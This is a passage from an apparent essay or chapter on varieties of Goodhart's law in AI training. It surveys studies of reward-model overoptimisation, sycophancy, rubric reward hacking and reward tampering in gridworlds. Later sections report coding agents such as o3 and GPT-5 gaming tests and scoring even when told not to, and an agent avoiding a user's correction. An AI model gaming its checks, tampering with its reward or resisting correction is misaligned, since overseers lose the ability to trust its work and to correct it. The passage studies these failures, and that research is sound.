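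### The over-optimisation experiments of 2022

Measuring this effect precisely would have required many human judgements. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

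They then optimised a language model against each proxy in one of two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

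$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the best-of-$n$ score would peak at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and fall back to zero when $d$ is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

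They also matched the terms to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. If the only problem were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. They therefore attributed the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit. They expected causal effects to look like regressional ones in this setting, and thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies.

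One calculation supports treating the terms separately. Suppose a developer divides reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each. If the coefficients stay the same and distances add up across rounds, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$. Fresh labels from the region that the language model has reached would reduce the loss associated with $\beta$, but not the regressional loss in $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues did not test this. Matching each term to a kind of loss is also an interpretation of the curves, since noise that is heavy-tailed or depends on the goal could also produce a decline.

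In this design the gold model is both the judge and the true goal, so $J-V$ is zero by construction, and the whole decline in the gold score comes from error in predicting the judge. Gao and colleagues call the absence of a gap between the judge and the true goal their main limitation. Human judges may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

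A later study with the same kind of synthetic judge asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. Both their theory and their experiments suggest that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}},$$

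where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. A developer should therefore increase $K$ only with the logarithm of $M$. Since best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of about $\log n-1$, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double $\log M$ and raise the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent.

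For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the peak gains almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The theory also explains only a ceiling on performance. It treats answers as independent draws from a bell curve and shows that a limited set of comparisons contains information about only a limited number of them. Further optimisation would therefore be useless, but it would have to be harmful to produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

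### Mispredicting the judge

Comparing a reward model's choices with people's reveals $\hat R-J$. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then asked people and models which version was better, collecting three human judgements for each of 100 pairs per feature. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of comparisons. For reward models, the rate was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness but only about 15 per cent for lists.

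The exaggerated features had a slightly negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12 on average) and a clearly positive one with those of a strong reward model (0.36). The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model could show model insufficiency by learning these modest tendencies as general rules and applying them to answers that are worse in every other way. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the exaggerated version loses, the conflict fell to 32.5 per cent.

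Different people labelled the training data and took part in the test, so some of the conflict may reflect disagreement between judges. For flattery, the reward models scored the exaggerated version higher about as often as people preferred it. Predicting these judges more accurately would not remove the preference for flattery, because the judges share it.

### When the judge rewards the wrong thing

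Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, isolate $J-V$ by assuming that the reward model is fitted perfectly to unlimited comparisons. Any remaining tendency to agree with a user's false belief must then come from what the judges reward. The usual form of training multiplies the language model's original probability for each answer by $e^{br}$, where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

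Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and judges give agreement 1 point more than correction. With $b=1$ the share of agreeing answers rises to 40 per cent, and with $b=3$ to 83 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimisation increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Strong optimisation depends on the highest rewards, which can favour correcting answers even when the average favours agreeing ones.

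Suppose every correction earns 1 point and agreeing answers earn nothing, except for one in a hundred that is so charming that judges give it 6. Agreement then earns 0.06 points on average. At $b=0.5$, optimisation reduces the share of agreeing answers from 20 to 15 per cent, but the share rises to 32 per cent at $b=1$ and 98 per cent at $b=2$. This is an extremal failure in the specification, because the judges' scores were predicted correctly but the judges themselves reward truth in ordinary cases and charm at the top of the scale.

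Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. But the reward models had prediction errors of their own, so the judges may not be responsible for all of the 30 to 40 per cent.

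### Both errors in one experiment

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two errors separately in the same training runs. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and a second model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met. The verifier can misapply the rubric, which corresponds to mispredicting the judge, or the rubric itself can reward the wrong things.

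To detect misreadings, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of three stronger models from different developers. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly counted as met and measured the share that all three models rejected. With a weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. Better prediction of the judge therefore removed most of this error and stopped it from growing under optimisation.

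The rubric still caused problems. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the original model for 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges from the same panel who did not see the rubric preferred the original for 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for accuracy. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. Covering more of the listed points usually improves an answer, until it is so long that padding and mistakes outweigh the extra coverage.

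The strong verifier also reduced the decline in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95, so both errors contributed to the loss under the weak verifier. The main uncertainty is that the panel stands in for both the careful judge and the true goal. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, but they may share blind spots. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an error common to all judges remains when a developer combines them.

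### Whether "extremal" only means distribution shift

Distribution shift is the machine learning term for what happens when a model is applied to data unlike its training data. If extremal Goodhart is the same thing, the variant adds nothing and belongs with prediction errors. Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede this when they say that a form of extremal Goodhart occurs in statistics as "out of sample prediction". Gao and colleagues likewise treat a reward model's failures outside its training distribution as a case of extremal Goodhart.

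Distribution shift alone does not make optimisation harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant still ranks all outputs correctly. Optimisation does harm only when the error favours some outputs over others, and an optimiser selects the outputs whose scores are too high. In ordinary distribution shift, the new data are not selected for the model's errors.

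This affects which tests can find the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a judge that overrates outputs which the original language model rarely produces. A developer would miss this error in ordinary samples but find it in samples from the optimised model. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a greatly inflated score. A developer who checks 1,000 random outputs has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, but best-of-10,000 sampling will find and select one about 63 per cent of the time. If the judge instead underrates typical outputs, the error shows up in the original model's samples but not in the optimised model's, because optimisation has moved the model away from typical outputs.

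A proxy may fail even when the optimiser stays within a familiar regime. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the verifiers' mistakes into types, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The mix of types barely changed during training or between the weak and strong verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes. The language model seems to have produced more of the answers that the verifier already misjudged, which is closer to selecting for existing errors than to entering a new regime.

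The objection applies to the boat race only if we stretch the term "distribution shift". The designers wrote the reward by hand, so there was no training distribution for the boat to leave. One could treat the races they had imagined as a sample and say that circling fell outside it, but then the shift would be in the designers' expectations, not in the planner's forecasts. More data about boats and green blocks would have improved those forecasts without changing what earned reward.

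## Causal Goodhart: acting on the proxy instead of the goal

A planner can run into the regressional and extremal variants just by choosing among existing options. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, an action that changes the proxy's value. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of eating caviar to become rich. Someone who already eats caviar probably has more money than average, but buying it only costs money.

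Picking the algorithm that does best on some test inputs is pure selection, because the choice doesn't affect how well the algorithm works. An engineer who keeps editing one algorithm until it passes the same tests is intervening, and may raise the score without improving the algorithm. Coding agents have since made many errors of this kind, although in 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example and expected AI systems to avoid such errors easily.

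### Selection and intervention

Suppose lunch robots serve many buildings on the campus. Where deliveries are reliable, people rate the robot more highly, and they also eat better because they don't skip lunch. Let $X$ be a building's reliability, $M$ its average rating and $G$ how well its people eat. The university cares about $G$ but sees only $M$. Reliability follows a standard normal distribution, and the rating and the goal each add their own independent standard normal noise:

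$$M=X+\varepsilon_M,\qquad G=X+\varepsilon_G.$$

The rating has variance 2 and its covariance with the goal is 1, so

$$E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G,M)}{\operatorname{Var}(M)}\,m=\frac{m}{2}.$$

A building with a rating of 2 therefore has an expected goal value of 1. On average, half of that rating comes from reliability and half from noise, and only the reliability also improves the lunches.

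Suppose the robot's screen starts to preselect a high score, so that every building's rating becomes 2. The rating no longer gives any information about reliability, and the deliveries have not changed. The expected value of the goal is therefore 0, the average for all buildings.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator can intervene. Preselecting the score is metric manipulation, because it sets the metric and changes nothing else.

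In a shared-cause intervention, the regulator acts on $X$. If the university raises reliability to 2 everywhere, the expected rating and the expected goal both rise to 2, which is a better result than picking a highly rated building. But the correlation between rating and goal falls from 0.5 to zero, because only the two independent noise terms still vary, so further selection by rating is useless. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, after which the scores on two tests may correlate less, though they note that the overall outcome need not be worse.

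The third case is an intermediary intervention, which acts on a variable between the goal and the metric. Suppose a good lunch improves people's afternoon mood, which determines how they rate the service. Free coffee at three o'clock would improve their mood and raise the ratings without improving the lunch. If mood equals the goal, lunch quality, plus standard normal noise, observing a mood of 2 predicts a goal of about 1.3, while producing a mood of 2 with coffee leaves the expected goal at 0.

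### Two agents that take the same action

Two agents both preselect the high score. The first wants people to eat well. Its world model contains the correct statistical relationship between ratings and lunches but treats the rating as a cause, so the agent expects a rating of 2 to produce a goal value of 1.

The second agent understands the causal structure perfectly. It is instructed to raise the rating, and its specification gives it half a point per unit of rating because past data suggested that ratio. It expects to score 1 and expects the lunches to stay the same.

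| Agent | Predicted score | Real outcome scored by U | Real outcome scored by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the goal, wrong about the cause | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Told to raise the rating, right about the cause | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both agents do the same thing and fall short by 1. The first agent's shortfall is all prediction error, and the second's is all specification error.

A randomised trial would distinguish the two agents. If the university preselected high scores in a randomly chosen half of the buildings, it would find no difference in how people ate. The first agent would learn from this and start working on reliability, while the second would carry on because it had expected that result. To fix the second agent, the university has to change the agent's objective to the lunches themselves, and then its accurate world model becomes useful immediately.

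An agent can also have both faults. Suppose it is told to raise the rating and also believes that high ratings make people eat well. As with Wednesday's delivery, both faults need repair. If only one is corrected, the agent will still pursue the rating, either because it is rewarded for it or because it thinks a higher rating leads to better lunches.

### Whether the effect needs a mistake

Manheim and Garrabrant first say that causal Goodhart does not require an incorrect understanding, and later that it comes from mistaken understanding or a lack of foresight. The two agents help reconcile these statements.

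The statements are compatible if they answer different questions. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. Preselecting the score destroys that relationship regardless of what anyone believes, so a Goodhart effect in this sense doesn't require a mistake. The later passage is about why a regulator who wants the goal would preselect the score when doing so doesn't help achieve it, and a mistake is the natural explanation for that.

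Their windmill example shows the difference. A regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but a large group of windmills slows the wind and makes the model wrong. A regulator who knows this will still change the relationship between the old wind map and the power available, but will build fewer windmills and lose no achievable benefit. A regulator who doesn't know it will build too many, as will one who could have worked it out but overlooked it. In a planner, that oversight is also a prediction error.

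Mateusz attributes cases like the windmills to an incomplete causal diagram. Strictly, an agent cannot break a causal diagram by acting on one of its variables. It only seems to do so when the diagram omits something, in this case the effect of windmills on wind. So for an agent that wants the goal, a loss from causal Goodhart is a prediction error.

That conclusion doesn't cover the agent told to raise the rating. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition refers to a goal that the optimiser intends, and this agent never intended good lunches. The definition fits only if the optimiser is the university, acting through the agent, in which case any mistaken belief is the university's.

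### Tampering with the reward

An agent tampers with its reward when it raises that reward by interfering with the process that computes it. Krakovna and Kumar's scheme treats this as causal Goodhart. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies tampering in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One tile sets whether each diamond there earns +1 or −1, another does the same for rocks, and the agent flips a value by stepping on its tile. At first the values wrongly reward rocks, but they change to the intended ones if the agent visits a tile that represents the user.

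The best policy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both values to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The agent can predict this observed reward exactly. If the specification is to maximise whatever reward the process produces, the prediction error is zero and the specification error is 4.

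The remedies that Everitt and colleagues analyse change what the agent optimises and leave its forecasts alone. One makes the agent score all its imagined futures with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by flipping a value later. But if the agent anticipates that a different reward function would change its future actions, it avoids the user's correction, keeps its faulty values and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its current function would always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

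Another remedy is to have the agent pursue the reward function that the user intends, and treat the data the user provides as evidence about it. Flipping a tile doesn't change what the user wants, so the agent goes to the user for information instead. The designers must still tell the agent how the data relate to the user's wishes. It can't learn that from experience, because it never observes the intended reward.

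Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from the wider problem of gaming. The boat that circled the green blocks earned an unintended reward without changing how the game awarded points, so preventing tampering would not have helped. They say their remedies leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### The falsified sensor

In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on the diamonds visible in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. Suppose it covers its view with four fakes and goes to the goal area, which contains no real diamonds.

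Whether this is a prediction error depends on what the specification scores. If it counts diamonds in the image, the planner predicts 4, the image shows 4 and the designer gets no diamonds, so the error is entirely in the specification. If it counts diamonds on the ground, the planner can make the same mistake only if its world model treats the image as an accurate record of the ground. The planner then predicts 4 diamonds where there are none, which is a prediction error.

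Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there. If the car mistook the false reading for its real location, it would need better navigation, but if it detected the error and stopped anyway because its reward depended on the reading, it would need a different reward.

One proposed solution rewards the agent for what it believes about the world instead of for the reading. An agent that knows about the pictures on its lens then gains nothing from them, because it doesn't believe the diamonds exist. Safety then depends on the world model. If the model is trained only to predict future images, keeping track of real diamonds improves its predictions only when the diamonds can affect a later image. In this grid they can, because the agent can clear its view again. The reward function must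 also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

Everitt and colleagues derived their results from causal diagrams and did not train agents to test them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returned to safety gridworlds with language models as the agents. Training directly on the observed reward reliably increased that reward but did not improve, and sometimes reduced, a hidden measure of safe performance. The paper suggests that better exploration, or better credit for the actions that led to a reward, may not solve the problem. This would be expected if the reward is at fault, because an agent that learns more efficiently still learns to pursue the same reward.

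### Reward models that learn length

Both of the agents described above can appear in the same system when it is trained from human feedback. Gao and colleagues suppose that answer length and quality have a common cause, such as how informative an answer is. A reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, which is the first agent's mistake of treating a correlate as a cause. The language model resembles the second agent because it raises the score it was given, possibly by writing longer answers that are no better.

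Gao and colleagues don't separate selection from intervention in their example, but the two can have different effects. Best-of-$n$ sampling selects from answers that the model has already written. If the longer answers are still more informative, selecting by length helps a little. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so it can add length without adding information.

Several methods try to remove such spurious features, which accompany quality without causing it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes Crome, which trains the reward model on altered answers to teach it to tell real improvements from changes of style. The examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues added to their training data had a similar purpose but only modestly reduced conflicts with human judgement. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling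 in RLHF* (2026) describes a method that splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports that predicted rewards became much less sensitive to the length of mathematical answers and to sycophantic phrasing.

A less sensitive reward model does not guarantee a better language model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. They compared no penalty with two strengths of penalty, repeating each run four times. From no penalty to the strongest:

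| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues think that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models score confident-sounding answers higher, so the language model exploits confidence instead of length, though both are spurious features.

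Their penalty was not a causal correction. The usual method, which they describe as associational, estimates how strongly the reward depends on length and subtracts that amount. This removes a correlation found in one set of answers, but optimisation then produces a different set. Identifying what causes quality would require assumptions that preference data cannot support.

They also retested a published correction on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-$n$ sampling only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models preferred shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

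Lamparth and colleagues prove that adding more scores can't fix this kind of check. A correction that works, one that moves the bias to another feature and one that overshoots can all look identical on a fixed set of answers, even to someone who knows the true reward of every answer. A developer can tell them apart by measuring the language model's answers after optimisation, as long as the developer also tracks the other features. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to do this. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) at least corrects five biases together by adjusting selected neurons, but it tunes the adjustment on 500 examples from a fixed benchmark.

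Removing a reward model's preference for length can correct either prediction error or specification error, so it is easy to misdescribe what the change fixes. If the judges are indifferent to length, the change makes the model better at predicting their judgments. If they do like long answers, it makes those predictions worse, but may bring the objective closer to what the developer wants.

### Coding agents that satisfy the tests

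A programmer's tests are a metric for whether a program does what its description says. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two standard collections of coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. An agent could then pass only by violating the description, even though its instructions were to put the description first. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks from large software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. On short self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent.

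These rates don't show what the agent believed. It might have thought the test was right and the description out of date. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides more direct evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores by subverting the scoring of a task. After o3 made one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" in 10 out of 10 trials. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

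The first answer fits an agent that understands the situation and pursues the metric anyway. METR draws the same contrast with the boat race, where the system had no general knowledge it could use to work out what people intended. However, an answer given afterwards is imperfect evidence, because when asked, a model may recognise a problem that played no part in its planning.

If an agent games a task only because it has misunderstood the goal, it should stop once someone explains what they want. In one METR task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, the model still gamed the task in 14 of 20 runs. Such behaviour occurred in 0.7 per cent of runs in METR's main collection of tasks, but was over 43 times as common in a second collection, where the model could often see the whole scoring function.

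Zhong and colleagues got a much larger effect from instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. Under the loosest wording, the program had to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the original rate may be due to confusion about which mattered more. On the larger software tasks, a similar change only cut the rate from 66 to 54 per cent. Allowing the agent to stop and ask for human help then cut it to 9 per cent. The agent had to detect that something was wrong with the task to use that option properly, which suggests that it often could.

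Ambiguous problem descriptions probably account for some cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that coding agents gamed ambiguous problems far more often than unambiguous ones, although it compared only nine ambiguous problems with 145 others. When a description is ambiguous, an agent that follows the tests may simply have guessed wrongly about what the user wants.

Greater capability does not seem to solve the problem. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, three of them coding tasks, and every model they tested gamed most of the eight at least some of the time. In one setting, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a rating link, and the researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for angry customers than for others. Omitting those links raises the average rating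 without improving the service.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. Part of the increase may be due to skill, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. Still, if poor understanding were the main cause of gaming, better reasoning should reduce the rate.

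Most published rates combine the two kinds of error. NIST, the US standards agency, counts cheating in evaluations without trying to determine whether the model knew its solution was unwanted. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming in long coding projects by comparing a program's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. Some of the gap comes from deliberate exploits, and some from features that work separately but fail together, which an agent could produce while believing the program worked. To separate the two, one could ask the agent to forecast its held-out score before those tests run. An agent that wrongly believed its program worked would forecast too high a score, while one that had knowingly satisfied only the visible tests would forecast a low score if it answered honestly.

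## Adversarial Goodhart: other agents who respond to the proxy

In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the proxy to diverge from the regulator's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use this term for a teacher changing pupils' grades when a school board uses the grades to judge the teacher. The same act is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the one who wants to know what the pupils have learned.

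"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" divides adversarial Goodhart by how the other agent gets involved. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a goal of its own and exploits the regulator's choice of metric, perhaps without the regulator knowing. In a cobra effect, the regulator recruits the agent by offering a reward that depends on the metric.

### The Campbell's law model

The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes. Manheim and Garrabrant named their model of adversarial misalignment after this warning. With R for the regulator and A for the agent, it is

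$$M_R=G_R+X,\qquad M_A=G_A\cdot X.$$

The regulator's metric $M_R$ is its goal plus an error $X$. The agent knows this and, before the regulator chooses, filters the available cases by $M_A$, the agent's own goal multiplied by $X$.

Suppose the university picks lunch menus by a tasting panel's score. Let $G_R$ be how well a menu feeds people and $X$ be the panel's error, where $G_R$ and $X$ are independent standard normal variables. Half of all menus are profitable for the caterer ($G_A=1$) and half are not ($G_A=-1$). The caterer submits only menus for which $G_A\cdot X$ is above 1. These are the profitable menus that the panel overrates by more than 1 and the unprofitable menus that it underrates by more than 1.

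Half of the submitted menus are still unprofitable, so the filter does not help the caterer until the university chooses. But a submitted menu with a score of 3 is profitable more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Its expected quality is only about 1.2, compared with 1.5 without the filter, because the caterer has held back every menu that the panel judged almost correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant say that $G_A$ and $M_A$ are uncorrelated over all cases when $X$ is normally distributed, but this also requires $X$ to average zero. If the panel overrated menus in general, the filter would favour profitable ones even before the university chose.

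The caterer never alters a menu and only makes regressional Goodhart worse, but other agents intervene directly. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of electricity grids that set prices by a known formula. The owner of a power plant can time the plant's maintenance to move those prices, as Enron did legally.

### Cobra effects

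In the story behind the name "cobra effect", British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the events "supposed", and The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) finds little historical evidence for them.

In their model, the bounty adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent already wanted. A normal cobra effect is causal Goodhart carried out by the agent instead of the regulator. The agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator left out, often because that cause had never varied. Nobody had farmed cobras before, so the authorities had no reason to distinguish the number of skins handed in from the number of wild cobras killed.

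In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects among existing cases, which produces a regressional or extremal effect. Suppose hunters killed snakes in a remote forest and collected the bounty on them. Skins had indicated safety when people killed the cobras they met in town, but killing a snake in the forest would not make anyone safer.

Carbon markets offer a better-documented case. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas and a waste product of making a refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Destroying it cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* compared periods with and without credits and found that factories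 produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined plants in Russia covered by a related scheme. It found that their output of waste gases rose sharply after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The effect on total emissions is less certain. Carbon Pulse describes a study which found that some HFC-23 projects in developing countries received too many credits and others too few, and that the excess and the shortfall may have cancelled out.

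### The bounty with two different officials

Suppose the bounty brings in 1,000 skins. Farms supply 900 of them, and hunters supply the other 100 by killing wild cobras. The breeders also keep 300 live snakes that would not otherwise exist, so the country has 200 more cobras than before. The true goal V is the reduction in live cobras, so V = −200.

One official wants fewer cobras and wrongly expects every skin to come from a wild snake. Another has orders to maximise the number of skins and correctly expects people to farm cobras.

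| Official | Predicted score | Real outcome scored by U | Real outcome scored by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants fewer cobras, overlooks the farms | 1,000 | −200 | −200 |
| Must collect skins, expects the farms | 1,000 | 1,000 | −200 |

The breeders behave the same way in both cases, and the shortfall is always 1,200. All of it is prediction error if the official wants fewer cobras but overlooked the farms, and all of it is specification error if the official knows about the farms but has orders to collect skins. The first official would cancel the bounty on learning about the farms. The second already knows about them, so someone has to change the orders.

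The carbon credits can also be described either way. A government that bought credits only to meet its Kyoto target got what it wanted, even if a factory had produced the gas to destroy it. The scheme required emission reductions to be real and additional to what would have happened anyway. If its designers wanted such reductions and did not expect factories to produce more of the gas, they made a prediction error.

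### The Lucas critique

Economists have a general account of the official's mistake in overlooking the farms. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticised the usual way of comparing government policies. Forecasters fitted a model of the economy to past data, simulated each policy and could rank the results by a "social objective function". This framework already separates the world model from the specification, and Lucas's criticism concerns only the model.

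The model's parameters summarise how people make decisions. Those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so the parameters change when policy changes. Lucas stresses that this problem would remain even if forecasters had known the true parameters before the policy changed.

In one of Lucas's examples, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When all prices rise faster than expected, sellers partly mistake this for higher demand for their own goods and produce more. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and each additional percentage point has raised output by half a per cent. A forecaster might conclude that steady inflation of 4 per cent would keep output 1 per cent above trend, but the gain disappears once sellers expect 4 per cent.

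"Adversarial" is a misleading word for the sellers, because they are not trying to defeat the policy. Lucas also thought people's responses could become predictable if the government announced a clear rule and people understood it. A forecaster would then have to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule, instead of treating past behaviour as fixed.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies the same problem in machine learning. In its example, a school wants to admit pupils who will do well. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but parents who learn that the school selects pupils this way can buy books that nobody reads.

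They model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and Contestant may then pay to change an applicant's features. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will pay anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Jury scores well if its decisions match the correct label for each applicant's original features.

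Suppose the correct rule is to accept children from homes with at least 100 books, and each book costs 0.04. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, it will admit every child whose home started with 51 or more. With a cut-off of 149, a family with 100 books will buy the other 49, but a family with 99 will find the 50 it needs too expensive. Every decision is then correct, although many qualified families have to buy useless books. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that manipulation harms the decision-maker only when the applicant is unqualified, since a qualified applicant who manipulates still gets the right decision.

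The school had the right objective and needed only to predict how parents would respond. But Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. They give an efficient method for a simpler class of costs, which includes the cost of buying books. In a test on review spam from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was substantially wrong.

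A decision-maker can also learn how people respond by observing them. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, assume that the decision-maker knows neither what the applicants want nor their original features. Their algorithm learns from applicants' responses to successive rules and, for a broad family of cost functions, comes to perform nearly as well as the best fixed rule would have. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to manipulate their features when they don't know the rule, so withholding it does not remove the need to predict their responses.

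Strategic classification can still involve specification error. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes improvement, in which applicants change features that cause success, from gaming, in which they change other features. Suppose the parents read the new books with their child, who becomes a better pupil. Hardt and colleagues' Jury would count admitting this child as a mistake because it judges applicants by their original features, which is the wrong objective for a school that wants able pupils.

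### Who applies the pressure and where the error lies

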